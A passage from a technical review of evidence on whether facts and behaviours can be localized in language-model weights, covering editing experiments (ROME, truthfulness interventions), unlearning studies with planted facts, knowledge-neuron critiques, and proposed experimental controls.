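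Later experiments supplied much of the missing evidence about causal tracing and ROME. In 2023, researchers found near-zero correlations between a layer's tracing effect and the success of edits there, which counts against the idea that edits work better where tracing effects are stronger. ROME succeeded at almost every tested layer of GPT-J, which counts against the idea that an edit must target the traced layer to work. The best layer to edit also varies with the score used. To judge whether an edit supports any other claim about location, a study needs to compare edits at the supposed location with edits at places that nobody has reason to think are special. Many editing studies leave this comparison out.

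### Edits to random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made that comparison for truthfulness. They started from Inference-Time Intervention, an earlier method that changes a model's activations as it generates text. They tested Alpaca-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. The model has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer).

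To find a location, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the output of each of the 1,024 heads to predict whether the model had just read a true or a false answer. They treated the 16 heads with the most accurate probes as the location of truthfulness.

The simple edit takes the average difference between a head's outputs on true and false answers and adds a multiple of it at every step of generation:

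h^(l) = h₀^(l) + α Σ_j W_j θ_j

Here h₀^(l) is the unedited state after the attention part of layer l, θ_j is the scaled difference for head j, W_j is the matrix that carries that head's output into the residual stream, and α sets the strength. The sum covers only the chosen heads. Wang and Veitch used other language models to rate the generated answers for truthfulness and informativeness, then multiplied the two averages to get a score. This penalizes a model that avoids falsehoods by giving uninformative answers.

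With this edit, the 16 chosen heads did much better than 16 random sets of the same size (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), many of which had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This result is weaker evidence for the location than it appears, because the same activations determined both where to edit and what to add. If a head's output barely separates true answers from false ones, the difference θ_j is mostly noise, so the edit will work poorly there whatever the head does in the model.

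Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each location. They used pairs of answers to the same question, one true (y⁺) and one false (y⁻), and minimized this loss:

Σ_i [ log( π(y_i⁺|x_i) / π₀(y_i⁺|x_i) ) − log( π(y_i⁻|x_i) / π₀(y_i⁻|x_i) ) − 1/(2τ) ]²

π is the probability the edited model gives to an answer and π₀ the probability before the edit. The loss is zero when the edit has favored the true answer over the false one by a fixed amount, set by τ, so pushing further brings no gain. The edit itself has the form:

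h^(l) = h₀^(l) + (a · o) Σ_j W_j b_j

The vector o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and training determines both a and b. Wang and Veitch confined the edit to certain heads by holding b at zero for all the others.

As a benchmark, they trained an update to the attention output matrices without restricting it to particular heads. The resulting model was almost perfectly truthful and informative. Optimized edits to the 16 chosen heads did about as well, but so did many of the optimized edits to the same random sets of heads that had performed badly with the simple edit.

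Wang and Veitch tested edits to single heads, which addresses the possible objection that 16 heads give an optimizer too much freedom. They drew 24 heads at random and optimized an edit for each one. Five matched the benchmark, and none of the five had a high probing accuracy. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would work equally well, though with only 24 draws the number could be anywhere from about 75 to 430. The other 19 heads fell short, so the choice of head did matter, but probing did not identify the heads that worked.

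These edits are less local than the phrase "single head" implies, because the formula restricts only what the edit adds. The factor a · o can still depend on the output of every head in the layer. Restricting a as well would test more strictly whether one head is enough.

The chosen heads still had a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers. This advantage was smaller than with the simple edit and did not carry over to generated answers. A model can give the true answer a higher probability than the false one and still write neither. The pairwise CounterFact scores have the same weakness. Wang and Veitch suggest that probing may find heads that matter for what the model "knows" and not for what it writes, but they do not consider the multiple-choice result rigorous evidence even of that. The conclusion about the same 16 heads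 therefore depended on both the quality of the edit and the choice of metric.

### What carries over to facts and weights

Wang and Veitch edited activations and ROME edits weights, but the two edits have the same mathematical form. Their optimized edit is equivalent to replacing the layer's attention output matrix W with W + (Wb)aᵀ. Like ROME's update to an MLP matrix, this adds the product of a column and a row. The row determines when the edit takes effect, and the column determines what it adds.

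ROME also optimizes the value it inserts separately at each layer, so the main lesson applies to it too. When an optimizer can produce the target behavior from many places, its success in one place is weak evidence of how the unedited model works.

The figure of 5 in 24 does not apply to ROME edits. Truthfulness is a broad tendency that affects answers on any subject, and Wang and Veitch trained on 6,560 pairs of answers to change it. A ROME edit concerns one fact, takes effect at the name of one subject and must not change what the model says about similar subjects. The truthfulness experiment had no equivalent of the neighborhood score and did not involve MLP layers.

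The closest equivalents for facts are the layer sweeps, whose results depend on the test. Moving a ROME edit in GPT-J from layer 5 to layer 20 hardly changed its efficacy but reduced accuracy on direct questions by about two-thirds. Editing a random layer is thus often as good as editing the supposed location when the model only has to repeat the edited sentence, but not when it has to use the new fact.

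Wang and Veitch also point out that "localization" can mean very different things. In the weakest sense, it means only that an edit at some location can change the behavior, which a successful edit proves by definition. In the strongest sense, the location is unique or at least necessary. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few attention heads would require the strong sense, because changes elsewhere could otherwise alter the behavior unnoticed. There may be useful meanings in between, but Wang and Veitch see none that would fit a location where edits work no better than at a random one.

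### A new answer by a different route

An edited model can also give the intended answer without processing it the way it processed the old one. Benz and colleagues examined one such case in GPT-2 XL, using the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". The unedited model continues with "South Africa". When they ranked its possible next tokens at each layer, the first related token, "Cape", entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" reached first place at layer 42.

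They then used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany. "Germany" ranked first by layer 24, 15 layers before anything related to the original answer had entered the top ten and 18 layers before anything related to it had ranked first. Results were similar when they edited layer 7, which causal tracing indicated for this prompt.

Benz and colleagues argue that if the edit had updated the stored birthplace, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. But "Germany" might instead emerge early because ROME inserts an unusually strong signal, even if that signal passes through the same components. Using ROME to reinforce "South Africa" at layer 17 could test this. If that answer also reached first place by layer 24, the strength of the edit would be enough to explain the result.

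The researchers chose this single example to demonstrate their tool, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. It does show that an output score does not reveal whether an edit replaced the old fact or overrode it, because the edit would pass an efficacy test in either case.

### Where the choice of location made a difference

Unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) is a harder test of where a fact is stored than inserting a new answer. An inserted answer can override the old fact without removing it from the weights, and the old fact may still surface when someone asks about it differently or trains the model further.

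In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing. They found that edits guided by tracing were often no better than updating the whole model, but they argue that a different kind of localization helps. Causal tracing and similar methods look for components that affect the final answer, and Guo and colleagues suspected that this favors components that read a fact from the residual stream and turn it into an answer. Changing those components could leave the fact available in another format, so they looked for the earlier MLP layers that put it into the stream.

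One of their datasets contains 1,567 athletes, each of whom plays one of three sports. They trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and selected the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so for that dataset they first found the components that act directly on the output, and then the MLP layers that contribute most through those components.

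They fine-tuned only the selected lookup layers of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give new answers while preserving other facts and general text prediction. For comparison, they ran the same training on components chosen by tracing, random components, random MLP layers, all MLP layers and the entire model. The lookup layers, traced components and random components had the same number of trainable parameters.

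The differences were large when the test used multiple-choice questions. After edits to 16 or 64 athletes, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new sport more often than the others did, by a margin of more than 40%. On CounterFact, lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice and paraphrase prompts, and made slightly fewer errors on neighboring facts. But when Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every athlete in one sport to golf, most locations did about equally well.

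When the edited models were retrained on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested on the other half, models whose edits were located using causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for models with lookup edits. This comparison was informative for only one task, because in the others the facts were either too easy or too hard to recover regardless of where the edit was made.

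Probes trained on unedited athletes could still recover the original sport from the early layers of the traced models with almost 100% accuracy, but were much less accurate on the lookup-edited models. This result is limited support because the lookup layers were chosen using the same kind of probe. The multiple-choice and retraining results do not have that problem.

This is the best evidence that location can matter, because it compares the same training in different places and does not rely on the edited prompt. It supports a claim about a stage of processing that spans several layers and is shared by a whole dataset, but it does not show which layer holds a particular fact. Depth could also explain part of the advantage, because the lookup layers come before the components that produce an answer, so a change there reaches every format the model might use later. Editing MLP layers just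 before the lookup range would test whether the advantage is specific to the lookup layers or whether other early layers work as well.

### Facts planted in known weights

Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, so a failed edit could mean either that location is irrelevant or that the localization was wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this ambiguity in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by choosing where to store the facts.

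In one experiment, researchers used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. They first trained a model on 90% of the set, then trained it on the remaining 10% while updating only a random tenth of the value vectors in its MLP layers. Whatever the model learned from those last questions therefore had to be in that region. Finally, they tried to remove this knowledge by updating either that region or another random region of the same size.

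The score covers the whole course of unlearning, because a model usually loses more of the knowledge it should keep as it forgets more of the knowledge being removed. It is the area under a curve that plots retention against forgetting, and higher values mean a better trade-off. The table gives averages over five runs for four standard unlearning methods.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, true region | Llama 3.1 8B, random region | OLMo2 7B, true region | OLMo2 7B, random region |
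|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing the true region made no detectable difference. The averages differed by at most 0.007, and every p-value was above 0.3. A small benefit could go undetected in five runs, but a benefit large enough to justify much effort on localization would have shown up.

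Lee and colleagues then used a more direct training signal, training the model to match the MLP outputs of a copy that had never seen the planted facts. The random region could reproduce those outputs about as well as the true region. In a separate test on facts the models had learned without restriction, three existing localization methods did worse on this trade-off score than a random choice of value vectors.

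A limitation is that training confined to a tenth of the value vectors may not store facts the way ordinary training does. Lee and colleagues also did not test whether the forgotten facts would return after further training, a test on which Guo and colleagues found a large difference.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) combined planted facts with such a test. They divided fictional people into six groups and trained each group's personal details into its own random 5% of a model's eligible weights. The model was meant to forget the details of three groups and keep the rest. Because they knew which weights held which details, they could measure whether an unlearning method changed the right ones. Their precision score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the true set ranks above one from outside it, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

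The table shows their results for email addresses in a 7-billion-parameter model. AlphaEdit is a successor to ROME and MEMIT, MemFlex uses gradients to choose modules, and SimNPO updates weights without first locating anything. OracleGrad is a simple gradient method that the researchers restricted to the true weights. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Method | Forget set: tokens reproduced (%) | Retain set: tokens reproduced (%) | Retain set: probability of answer (%) | Change in MMLU (points) | Precision |
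|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | 1.5 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 9.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

MemFlex and OracleGrad were equally successful when judged by the tokens they reproduced, but MemFlex was no better than chance at changing the right weights. The fourth column also shows damage that does not appear in the third. After MemFlex, the model still ranked the correct tokens highest on the retain set, but the probability it assigned to the full answers had fallen to almost zero.

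Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models on details of other fictional people and checked whether the forgotten email addresses came back. Many did in the AlphaEdit and MemFlex models, fewer in the SimNPO models, and the fewest in the OracleGrad models. But SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad for phone and license numbers, and no phone numbers came back with MemFlex in the larger model.

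Two features of the study's design limit what it shows about location. First, OracleGrad differs from the other methods in both its training objective and the weights it changes, so its advantage could come from either. Applying the same objective to an equally large random set of weights would separate the two, but the study has no such control. Second, the planted details are scattered evenly over nearly all layers, so a method that works by choosing layers cannot benefit from a good choice. AlphaEdit's score of 0.500 is therefore no evidence about whether tracing can find the right layers in an ordinary model.

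Side effects may also depend on how much structure different kinds of knowledge share within the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small models on Wikipedia, separating biology from other subjects to different degrees. They then removed biology with three standard methods that used no information about how the models were trained. For the same amount of biology forgotten, the models with the most separation lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the least separated model under two methods, and about three-quarters as much under the third.

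An edit may therefore have few side effects because the model keeps the edited knowledge separate from other knowledge, whether or not the edit was made where that knowledge is stored. But the training that produced this separation also directed biology knowledge into a small set of designated heads and neurons, so it may have changed how localized the knowledge was as well as how entangled it was. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not vary entanglement alone.

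### Whether the located thing is a fact

The knowledge-neuron thesis makes a stronger claim than ROME does, that a fact can be traced to a few individual MLP neurons, typically two to five. Its supporters tested this by switching those neurons off and found that the right answer became less probable. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same procedure to grammar.

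Researchers searched BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, for neurons behind the agreement between words such as "these" and the nouns that follow. The same neuron appeared in the results for every pair with "these" or "those", and another appeared for most pairs with "this" or "that". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely and most singular words more likely. By several measures, grammar was as localized as facts, and the neurons for both were in the same upper layers.

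Switching off the neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.66% and 47.86% for editing facts through knowledge neurons. So a measurable shift in probability can look like a successful edit even when the model nearly always gives the same answer as before.

The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which often occurs with plural nouns but is not itself plural. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights store not knowledge but "token expression patterns", which reflect how words occur together. Causal traces for grammar, and many for facts, also lacked the clear division between early MLP layers and late attention that Meng and colleagues had reported.

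They also tested whether ROME's edits carried over to reversed statements and synonyms. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit that changed its answer for who treats a toothache to a lawyer, it still answered with a dentist for "tooth pain". On their datasets, ROME changed the edited statement itself at least 96% of the time, but did much worse on these two tests.

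The synonym failure counts more against ROME than the reversal failure. Meng and colleagues had already said that a fact and its reverse need separate edits, so the reversal failure contradicts a philosophical idea of knowledge more than their account of storage. The synonym failure is more serious for any claim that an edit changes what the model represents, because "toothache" and "tooth pain" mean the same thing. This failure is consistent with how ROME works, since the method relies on the key that particular words produce.

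Whether to call the stored patterns knowledge is partly a matter of definition. The more practical point from the grammar experiment is that a localization method that gives equally sharp results for facts and for plural agreement has not found anything specific to facts. *Knowledge Localization* likewise criticizes the assumption behind knowledge neurons as too rigid and as neglecting the role of attention in expressing a fact. Niu and colleagues think interpretability could still help with editing, and they expect better results from studying the whole circuit that produces an answer, including attention.

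### Controls for a convincing test

Some recent studies include several controls. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) edits features to make a chosen language a model's default, and compares these edits with edits to random feature sets of equal size and to layers outside the chosen range. It also checks that an edit for Hindi does not make Spanish more likely, and that the effect disappears when the chosen features are switched off. However, it applies the same simple edit rule to the random sets as to the chosen features, and this kind of comparison was misleading in the case of truthfulness. Switching off the chosen features shows that this edit works through them, but another edit might have the same effect without them.

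A convincing test of where a model stores a fact would need stronger versions of these controls:

- The researcher states beforehand whether the place is supposed to be sufficient, necessary or better than the alternatives, and whether "place" means a layer, a range of layers or particular weights.
- Random places of equal size, some at a similar depth, get their own optimized edits. Tuning is separate for each place.
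- Edits are weak enough to keep scores away from their maximum, or the comparison is the smallest change in weights that reaches a given level of success.
- The analysis compares localization strength with edit success fact by fact, using several wordings to check that the localization is stable.
- Disabling the place removes the old fact and leaves similar facts intact.
- Scoring includes generated answers, other formats and questions that use the fact as a second step. The IFMET ablation shows why efficacy alone is not enough. Matching control questions detect a model that simply repeats the edit target.
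- Further training on other facts does not bring the old answer back.
- The same localization method finds facts that the researcher has planted in known places, and does not give equally sharp results for unrelated behavior such as grammar.

The main studies each applied some of these controls:

| Study | Same training at random places of equal size | True location known | Test after further training |
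|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Veitch | Yes | No | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boglioni and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |

The most useful next experiment would fill the gap in the last two rows. A researcher could plant facts in known layers, remove them by applying the same method to either those layers or random ones, and then train both sets of models further on unrelated facts. If the old answers returned only in the models edited at random layers, that would show that location matters for removing a fact, even though ordinary scores could not detect the difference.
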